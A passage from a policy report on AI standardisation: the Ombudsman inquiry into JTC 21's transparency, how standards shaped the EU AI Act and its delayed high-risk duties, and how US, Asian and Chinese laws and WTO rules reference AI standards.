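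The Commission also replies that it reviews the finished standard. If a company got a clause into a standard and the clause contradicted the AI Act, officials could refuse to cite the standard, as they did with the lift buttons. This is a substantial safeguard, but where the Act is open-ended, several texts could satisfy it, and the committee chooses among them. Two ways of measuring accuracy might both be lawful while one is much cheaper for vendors. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements, so its review cannot show whose interests a lawful choice served.

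EU law already has a model for being more open without holding every discussion in public. When the Commission adopts detailed measures to implement a law, committees of national officials usually examine them first. A public register contains these committees' agendas, summary records and draft measures, and lists the authorities and organisations that the members belong to. These rules do not bind JTC 21, which is a private committee, but they suggest that a body can disclose such information and still get its work done.

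### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Before it complained, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission on 12 May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects, which was drafting EN 18286. The Observatory had also commissioned a legal study, which it sent to the Commission.

It complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, before it had an answer to its request. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

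The Commission answered the request on 28 August. It said that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing who employed the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review of this answer but did not. The Commission later said that the complaint mentioned neither this request nor a meeting between the two sides in January.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions about the Commission's oversight, the secrecy rules and the balance of interests. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She wrote that the Commission's earlier disclaimer of responsibility seemed difficult to reconcile with recent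 case law.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that she had quoted this disclaimer incompletely, because its letter had also mentioned its power to endorse or reject finished standards. It now confirmed that it was responsible for detailed monitoring. But it rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, partly because someone would first have to assess how disclosing the membership or the documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

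Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but was not satisfied on transparency. She wrote again on 30 April, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her team asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

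The inquiry had already shown that the Commission could get information when it needed to. Its officials can log in to JTC 21's online folders, and it obtained documents from the standards bodies for the inspection. This access did not settle whether the Commission could make those bodies publish anything.

European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them. It was also working to increase civil society participation.

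The Ombudsman nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency in designing measures that play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use its means to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so. She cannot impose these suggestions, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are not EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory failed to show that the Commission had broken its duties, but it won support for its complaint about secrecy.

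In October 2026, seven weeks before the decision, the Commission proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012 with a new regulation that could do more than the suggestions. Standards bodies would have to publish a list of all the stakeholders who help develop each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies. The regulation would also let the Commission send requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

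The proposal would also put free access into law, through dedicated online repositories for standards developed under EU law. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) also reports that the proposal includes clearer deadlines and interim documents that companies could use while a full standard is being developed. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

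The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and decide what counts as a stakeholder. If a consultant could appear on the list under the consultancy's name alone, readers would still not know who was paying for the advice.

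## Have standards influenced the EU AI Act?

How much scrutiny these committees need depends partly on how much they have shaped the AI Act. The claim that standards have influenced the Act can mean that they supplied its wording, changed its timetable, or determine how companies comply, and each of these meanings needs its own evidence.

- For wording, a standard, or a draft that officials could have read, should predate the legal text and share distinctive phrases with it. A shared subject proves little, since anyone regulating software would think of risk and data.
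- For the timetable, legislators should have moved a date because standards were missing, and not have moved it, or not as far, if the standards had been ready.
- For practice, a company that follows a standard should do something different from one that has read only the Act, and the authorities should accept what it does.

### Where the requirements came from

When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, SC 42 had published little that could serve as a model. Four months earlier, ISO had counted six published SC 42 standards, most of them about big data. The table compares four of the Act's requirements with the closest earlier text and the SC 42 standard on the same subject.

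| Requirement | Closest earlier text | SC 42's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices | ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023 |
| Data (Article 10) | The 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group, on data quality and bias | ISO/IEC 5259 series, published from 2024 |
| Logging (Article 12) | The same guidelines, on traceability | ISO/IEC 24970, still a draft in mid-2026 |
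| Quality management (Article 17) | The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices | ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 |

The wording closely matches medical device law. The 2017 regulation requires makers of devices such as pacemakers to treat risk management as a "continuous iterative process" with "regular systematic updating". The 2021 proposal used both phrases for high-risk AI systems. Article 17's list of what a quality management system must contain begins with "a strategy for regulatory compliance", as does the medical device regulation's list.

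Standards committees that were writing about product safety long before SC 42 existed influenced the Act's wording, and their ideas reached it through product law. ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, dates from 2000 and already required manufacturers to keep identifying hazards and controlling risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is almost word for word the definition ISO and IEC have used in their guide on safety since 1999. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of how it defines risk, but ISO had helped establish the definition the Commission preferred.

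The Commission attributed the subjects of its requirements to the work of its High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from companies, universities and civil society. The explanatory memorandum to its proposal described the requirements as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines" that the group published in April 2019. The guidelines listed seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency, and privacy and data governance, but they were voluntary and fairly general. For example, they recommended that developers document data and decisions so that people could trace an error, but the duty to build automatic logs into a product came later.

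The 2021 proposal would have required logs to "conform to recognised standards or common specifications". Article 12 of the final Act omits this requirement, so providers may choose any logging method that serves the Act's purposes.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, published a comparison of existing standards with the proposal's requirements after the proposal came out. This order suggests that officials wrote the requirements first and then looked for standards to support them. Officials could still have read SC 42's unpublished drafts, and people who worked on both the standards and the proposal could have passed on ideas. But the distinctive phrases on risk and quality management can be traced to medical device law, which leaves little for those drafts to explain. There is no good evidence that AI standards supplied the Act's wording, including its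 definition of "AI system", which came mainly through the OECD.

### Two missed deadlines

The evidence on the timetable is much stronger. The Commission made its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. JTC 21 therefore started work on ten subjects using a draft of the law and waited more than a year for the final requirements.

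The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In a paper on the standards, Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre explained that high-risk duties were to follow after a transition of two or three years. JTC 21 was due to deliver the standards by April 2025. If it had met that deadline, companies would have had about 15 months to apply them before the first high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026.

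The problems of scope and fit that the Commission found in its February 2025 review take longer to fix than a badly worded clause, because narrowing one document can leave a gap that another has to fill. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warned in April of delays and said that public consultations would start over the summer. The first consultation for the Act started on 30 October.

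In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a version that matched the final Act. It had already announced the revision in its 2024 work programme for standards, so the change was not simply a reaction to the missed deadline. European Parliament Research gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides from CEN and CENELEC in a Council of the EU document give August 2026. JTC 21 missed it either way, having finished none of the requested standards by August 2025 and only EN 18286 by August 2026.

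On 30 September 2025, according to ETUC, the boards of CEN and CENELEC responded by halting the registration of new AI projects that did not directly serve the Commission's request, although they accepted that some of these met a market demand. The October measures, which included skipping a formal vote, came two weeks later. At a meeting during the enquiry on EN 18286, the Commission pressed for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls the "long-overdue standards".

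EN 18286 then failed its first vote, the enquiry that closed in January 2026. ETUC reported that the draft had too little support both by number of countries and by population. It drew 1,288 comments, or about 23 per page. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the group set aside five days in London in March for people who wanted an answer reconsidered. The failure probably explains why this standard went through a formal vote, since a draft could skip that vote only after a positive enquiry. The draft passed the formal vote, which closed on 11 June.

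By then legislators had nearly finished postponing the duties that the standards were meant to support. The Commission had proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Providers of AI for hiring, credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer.

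### Did missing standards cause the delay?

Legislators cited late standards as a reason for postponing the original date in two of the regulation's recitals. In recital 2, they wrote that late standards and late preparations by national governments had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". In recital 40, they cited "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the late establishment of national authorities. They concluded that the added costs of keeping the original date would outweigh the benefits.

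Legislators choose which reasons to put in recitals, and many people had wanted a delay for other reasons. In July 2025 leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, partly to allow time to simplify the rules. The Commission ruled out a pause, then proposed one four months later. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points to the language of competitiveness and "burden reduction" that surrounded the change. She considers the Act too demanding and thinks that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Even an official briefing for Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), describes the proposal as an attempt both to solve implementation problems and to reduce the regulatory burden.

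The two explanations are hard to separate because they reinforced each other. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025 and complained that the Act would apply before common standards existed. That October, LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025) reported that the late standards were fuelling calls to pause the high-risk duties. The missing standards gave the Act's critics a good argument, because even its supporters had to admit that companies lacked a tool they had been promised.

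The companies had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Those rules had applied since August 2025, and the 2026 regulation did not suspend them. The Commission had never requested standards for these models and instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. If they had only wanted to give industry more time, they would probably have postponed more of the Act. These choices fit the explanation in the recitals better, though they could also mean that high-risk duties worried more European companies than the general-purpose rules did.

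The same regulation also softened the duty to train staff in AI, simplified registration and moved machinery largely out of the Act's direct scope. Missing standards cannot explain these changes, so legislators would have wanted to lighten the Act anyway.

The code of practice for general-purpose models also shows that a law can go ahead without harmonised standards if the Commission provides a substitute. The Commission could have written common specifications for high-risk systems but did not plan to. Recital 40 lists common specifications and guidance among the things that were late, and the Commission was responsible for both. JTC 21's delay created the problem, and the Commission's choice not to provide a substitute helped make the delay a reason to change the law.

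Legislators also refused to make the timetable depend on standards. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply only once standards or other support tools were in place, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. That would have given anyone who wanted to delay the duties a reason to delay the standards, and some experts already suspected companies of doing that in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. Parliament and the Council kept the latest dates but dropped the link to standards, so the duties apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

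Missing standards probably contributed to the delay and made it easier to defend. They do not explain its exact length, and nobody can show that legislators would have kept the original date if JTC 21 had finished on time, because many national authorities were not ready either.

The delay gave vendors 16 more months to release systems that can remain exempt from the high-risk duties after December 2027. The duties do not generally apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, this exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A vendor that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements on risk, data or human oversight, while a competitor that releases one a month later must meet them all.

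### Which standards are ready

EN 18286 was still the only requested standard with legal effect in late October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, published in the Official Journal. The table gives the latest known stage of each document covering the Commission's ten subjects.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
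| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 and cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | At enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
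| Accuracy and robustness (two subjects) | Numbered prEN 18229-2 until early 2026 | Due to go to the Commission for a check in February 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development in July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026, after a rewrite |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

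The July entries come from Luxembourg's data sheet, *AI Act and Standardization*, which lists only the major projects and gives no new number for accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 is also working on methods for testing computer vision and language systems, which could help providers measure accuracy.

The new timetable is still tight for the logging standard. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If JTC 21 publishes the logging standard on 30 May 2027 as planned and the Commission works at the same pace, the citation will come around the end of August. The hiring vendor would then have about three months before its duties begin, instead of the 15 in the original plan. It can prepare from the draft, but it would have to redo that work if the final text changed, as happened with EN 18286, which was rejected in its first vote and approved in its second after revisions.

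The same problem could revive calls for another postponement. In recital 40, legislators asked the Commission to have support for companies in place "in due time". This puts pressure on the Commission but gives it no power over JTC 21's votes.

### What a standard adds in practice

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the first finished standard a fundamental step towards compliance. So far, the standard mostly helps companies prepare. They can already have the presumption of conformity with Article 17, but the article does not bind providers of high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. No authority has yet had to decide under Article 17 whether a company's use of EN 18286 was good enough.

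Fewer companies may need to follow all of EN 18286 than JTC 21 expected when it wrote the standard. The AI Act originally let only microenterprises, the smallest firms, meet its quality management duty in a simplified way. The 2026 regulation extends this option to all small and medium-sized firms, which make up most companies in the EU. A small vendor of hiring tools could still follow the standard to reassure a large customer, but it would have less legal reason to apply every clause.

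The logging draft shows more clearly what standards could change. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. It states what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the product after sale, but for most systems it does not list the events. The draft reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* gives examples, including changes in prediction accuracy, security and data quality. It also requires the provider to consider whether the harm from each hazardous situation it has identified would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause.

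The AI Act requires a provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the hiring vendor read only the Act, it might delete its logs after six months. But losing a chance at a job is arguably irreversible, and people may take years to notice that a tool has been marking down applicants with career breaks. Under the draft, the vendor would probably have to keep its logs for much longer, so an investigator could still examine them.

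The example meets the first half of the test for practice, because a careful vendor that followed the standard would act differently from one that did not. It does not yet meet the second half, because the text is a draft and the Commission has not accepted it.

A standard for the AI Act can also affect companies outside the Act's direct scope. Legislators moved AI in machinery to separate rules, but they decided in recital 42 that manufacturers could rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until machinery has its own. In recital 21, they asked the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the Act and a product law, and to base these on the standards already cited for each law. Text that JTC 21 writes now could therefore reappear in standards for toys or lifts.

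### How the law changed the standards

Most of the visible influence has been from the AI Act to the standards. The logging draft defines 26 terms and gives sources for 21. Eleven come from the Act, five from ISO and IEC texts, four from JTC 21's own documents and one from another EU law. For "AI system", JTC 21 copied the Act's definition instead of the one in SC 42's glossary. It changed one "may" to "can" because standards normally reserve "may" for permission.

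EN 18286 follows the law just as closely. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), has a separate group of definitions for terms relating to the Act. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) calls the standard "regulation-born" because its structure follows Article 17. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC. That meant giving up the convenience of a single text for Europe and the rest of the world, but nobody outside Europe could block a clause that the Act required.

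The clearest case of the Commission changing a draft is the cybersecurity standard. In late 2025 Commission officials reviewed the working draft and listed what JTC 21 had to improve before the text could carry a presumption of conformity. The drafting team responded with what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise", and the standard was still unfinished seven months later.

Other changes followed the Commission's checks, though the link is less certain. In February 2026 a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and JTC 21 had sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. By July the committee had split it into three, and no public document gives the reason. The Commission had criticised the structure of the drafts a year earlier, but the committee may instead have wanted the logging part to go ahead without waiting for the others.

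JTC 21 has since worked on the poor fit between drafts through its technical coherence forum, which looks for gaps, overlaps and terms that working groups use differently. This work matters to providers because the standards depend on each other. For example, the logging draft takes its definition of harm from the risk management draft, so a change to that definition could alter what the logging draft requires.

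Checking drafts before the public enquiry takes time. JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, but the German public could comment only from September 2026. Revising the scope took up part of those nine months. Checking only after publication could take longer, since a committee that learned of a legal fault then would have to reopen the text and perhaps vote again. But the early check lets officials influence a draft before people outside the committees can see it, and there is no public record of what they asked for.

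The Commission's influence is limited because its officials cannot draft standards or vote on them. The national bodies rejected the first version of EN 18286 even though the Commission badly wanted a standard. SC 42's work still reaches the Act through references. The European logging draft requires anyone who follows it to meet parts of ISO/IEC 24970, the international text on AI system logs. If the Commission cites the European standard with that reference in place, a European vendor that wants the presumption of conformity will have to follow some rules that an international committee wrote for worldwide use.

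## Influence on laws outside the EU

Laws outside the EU also refer to AI standards, but usually with weaker effects than in the EU. The US state law that relied most on these standards never took effect.

### Four ways to use a standard

Legislators can use a standard in at least four ways:

- They can require companies to follow it. China's 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content oblige providers to meet mandatory national standards.
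- They can make it part of a defence. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it "substantially complies" with a recognised risk management framework.
- They can ask companies to disclose what they do about standards. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".
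- They can copy its ideas without naming it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) described risk management as an "iterative process" with "regular, systematic review and updates". The EU AI Act has nearly the same wording, and the idea goes back to ISO's older work on medical devices.

Copying is the hardest form of influence to prove. The Colorado wording probably came from the EU, so it is good evidence of the AI Act's influence but only weak evidence of ISO's.

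### Colorado: a reference that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Companies using these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The act named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

One clause required a company that used such a system to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable given the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, as well as the company's size, how it used AI, and the sensitivity and volume of its data.

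If an employer with 300 staff had used the hiring tool and held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certificate would have been good evidence that its risk programme was reasonable. But in a suit by the state's attorney general, a court would have presumed reasonable care only if the employer had also met its other duties, including yearly impact assessments, notices to applicants and a way to appeal against a rejection. In the EU, by contrast, the presumption of conformity comes from following the standard itself.

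Another clause offered a full defence on stricter terms. The employer had to discover the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then correct it. It also had to comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. An employer that followed only ISO/IEC 42001 could have used it to justify its risk programme but might not have qualified for the defence. The employer had to prove that it met these conditions, and compliance with the NIST framework is hard to prove because the framework was not written as a list of pass-or-fail requirements.

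Governor Jared Polis signed a repeal of the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026, almost seven weeks before the act was due to take effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. No court had to decide what either reference meant.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, names neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor any NIST framework. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The hiring vendor will have to tell employers the tool's purpose, the kinds of data it was trained on and its known limits. An employer that rejects an applicant using the tool must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review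 the decision.

The new act still lets companies correct mistakes, but no longer requires them to follow a framework first. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the company gets 60 days to correct it, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Having an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't change a company's rights under this arrangement, which expires in 2030.

According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, legislators removed the duty of care, the risk management programme and the yearly impact assessments, following a working group's proposal almost word for word. The references to ISO/IEC 42001 served no purpose without those duties, so the repeal does not show that legislators had lost confidence in the standard. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the loss of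 safety and testing requirements.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation. It cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its own act as signs of these fears. The EU agreement cannot have prompted the Colorado proposal, because the working group released the proposal in March, but the European Commission had already suggested a delay the previous November.

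### Texas: a defence with easier alternatives

Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which has applied since January 2026, names only one document, NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement that applies NIST's general framework to systems such as chatbots. The act also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, since Colorado's legislators listed it among such frameworks a year earlier.

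Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation that a company could have corrected to $200,000 for one that it could not, and daily fines can be added. However, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers by testing, by receiving feedback from someone else, by following state agencies' guidelines, or by conducting an internal review. Only the internal review requires the company to follow a framework.

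This limits the framework's value. If the hiring vendor finds a violation by testing its tool, it has a defence even if it never consulted NIST's or ISO's work. Following a framework helps a vendor most when a manager or an internal auditor notices the problem in the company's own records.

The vendor may not need a defence. The act prohibits developing or using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and the gap between men and women in the hiring tool's results would not by itself prove that intent.

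### California: publish what you do

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Its clause on standards applies to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The clause does not mention ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, and it gives "industry-consensus best practices" the same status as formal standards. A developer could therefore cite guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, alongside a document from SC 42.

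The developer only has to describe its approach to standards, but it must then comply with the framework it publishes. If it writes that it will keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and lets the certificate lapse, it violates its framework and therefore the law. It promises much less by writing that it considered existing standards and found them too general for catastrophic risks. The clause can make a voluntary standard binding, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to commit to one.

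In return, the public gets information it would otherwise lack. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset on which companies adopt AI standards, and these published frameworks could supply part of one for the largest developers. How useful they are will depend on how much detail California expects, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists among the choices the state still has to make. The report describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while letting government check their claims.

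SB 53 refers to standards in one other place. The state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definitions should reflect "widely accepted national and international standards", among other things. A standard could therefore affect who has to comply, but only if legislators accept the advice.

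New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California may soon go further. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a separate law, SB 813, under which the state will approve independent auditors. Developers may volunteer for an audit, which will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" their liability if someone later sues them over harm. The state must set criteria for the auditors by May 2027, and could borrow from ISO/IEC 42006, SC 42's rules for auditors, or write its own.

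In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight". "Standards" here means requirements in the everyday sense. Rules that the state wrote itself would not draw on a standards body's work unless officials chose to adopt that body's text.

### What the citations prove

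| Law | Names ISO/IEC 42001? | Names a NIST framework? | What a company gains by following one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Yes | Yes | Evidence that its risk programme is reasonable, and part of a defence |
| Colorado, 2026 (applies from 2027) | No | No | No specific benefit |
| Texas, 2025 | No | Yes | A defence for violations found through internal review |
| California, 2025 | No | No | Something to report in its published framework |

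NIST has had more influence on these laws than the consensus bodies have. After Colorado's repeal, the only AI framework named in any of the three states' laws is NIST's, which is not a consensus standard. SC 42 has had a small indirect influence through NIST's definition of an AI system, which draws partly on SC 42's glossary. One likely reason for NIST's greater influence is that its documents are free and a state legislator can cite a federal agency more easily than a private body that sells its texts.

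Legislators were also citing frameworks before AI standards existed. In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes followed a recognised framework, such as certain NIST documents or ISO's information security series. Colorado's legislators may have adapted this kind of clause without studying ISO/IEC 42001 closely. They passed their act in May 2024, only five months after ISO and IEC published the standard, when there was hardly any evidence of how certified companies behaved.

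Legislators can find a document useful enough to cite without it changing what they require. One way to test its influence is to consider which duties would remain if the reference were removed. Without its references, Colorado's 2024 act would still have required a risk programme, yearly impact assessments and notices to applicants. The references would mainly have influenced how companies built the programme. In Texas, removing the reference would take a condition out of one defence and leave every prohibition in place. In California, developers would still have to publish a framework, but it would have to cover one topic fewer.

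The test cannot detect influence that came before the drafting. Legislators might have thought of requiring a risk programme only because NIST and ISO had made the idea familiar. Drafts and committee hearings could show this influence even though the finished text of a law cannot.

### Japan, South Korea and India

National standards bodies in Asia have adopted SC 42's texts more readily than legislators have cited them. Japan adopted ISO/IEC 22989, a glossary, as a national standard in 2023 and ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business draw some of their terms from the Japanese edition of the glossary. Japan's AI law of 2025 directs the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms but does not name a standard.

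Article 14 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science minister develop and publish AI standards and recommend that companies follow them. It also requires the minister to cooperate with international standards bodies. SC 42's work could therefore become part of official advice, but a recommendation is weaker than a legal defence, and the article does not commit the minister to any particular standard. The act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's approach, not SC 42's.

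India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged but still writes its own standards where it wants something more specific. The government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has published TEC 57050:2023, which sets out how to assess and rate the fairness of AI systems and includes a certification process. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) presents it as an example of turning a general principle into a procedure that assessors can repeat. Agarwal works for the Department of Telecommunications, which the centre is part of, so this judgement is not independent.

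Adopting a standard nationally does not oblige anyone to follow it, and is much easier than checking whether companies comply. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed how prepared 24 countries are for risks from advanced AI. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

### China: standards under state direction

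China has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard, but the state has much more control over standardisation there. Government bodies approve national standards, some of which are mandatory. Companies and researchers help draft them, but the government does not need their consensus to put a standard into force.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities issued measures that require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, supplies the details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. For example, the text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. Unlike with a harmonised standard in the EU, a provider cannot choose another method and argue that it works equally well.

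Chinese standards also set pass marks, which SC 42's standards lack. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published security requirements for generative AI services. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Although the document was not formally mandatory, providers used it for the security assessments that regulators expect before a public launch.

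These numbers were possible partly because the government had already decided which answers were unacceptable, including political ones. SC 42 has no authority to settle questions of value for its members. The comparison gives some support to the argument that requiring consensus makes it harder to agree on precise limits, but it is imperfect because the Chinese document covers one type of service, while SC 42's standards cover AI in general.

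### The World Trade Organization rule

Countries that write their own AI rules may have to justify them under trade law. Article 2.4 of the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" their technical regulations where such standards exist or are about to be completed. Members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems.

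The article would apply to an AI rule only if the rule is a technical regulation, meaning a mandatory rule about the characteristics of products or how they are made. The agreement covers goods, not services, so a safety rule for a robot with built-in AI clearly qualifies, but a rule for an online hiring service may not. California's requirement that companies publish a framework concerns their conduct and probably falls outside too. The EU notified the WTO of its proposed AI Act under this agreement in 2021, so it evidently thought that at least part of the Act might be covered.

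In the best-known case on Article 2.4, Peru challenged EU rules that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. An international food standard allowed other species to share the name with a qualifying word, such as the country of origin. Peru won in 2002, but the WTO's Appellate Body also ruled that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate for the other side's aims.

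This burden would be hard to meet in a dispute over AI. A country complaining that the EU should have based its quality management rules on ISO/IEC 42001 would have to show that the standard can achieve the EU's aims, which include protecting fundamental rights. The EU could reply that companies following ISO/IEC 42001 set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

A further difficulty is that EN 18286 is voluntary, and Article 2.4 covers only mandatory rules. CEN and CENELEC have accepted a separate WTO code for standards bodies, which contains a similar duty to build on international standards. But the code expressly allows exceptions where an international standard gives too little protection, and JTC 21 could rely on such an exception.

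The agreement also requires other countries to presume that a regulation in line with an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless they can show otherwise. The presumption covers only regulations with aims that the agreement lists, such as health, safety, the environment, national security and preventing deception. Preventing discrimination is not on the list, so a government that based a fairness rule for hiring tools on an SC 42 standard could not count on the presumption.

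No WTO ruling appears to have struck down or changed an AI regulation. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, which makes a binding ruling less likely. No known WTO dispute followed the EU's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001. The WTO rule may still have an effect by encouraging officials to start from an ISO text where one is suitable, as JTC 21 often does. Starting from an ISO text also has practical benefits, so it is hard to tell how much of the practice comes from trade law.

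Article 2.4 does little to constrain rules for the most advanced models. As long as no international standard sets out how to test these models for dangerous capabilities, each government can write its own rules on such testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that researchers did not yet know how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive.
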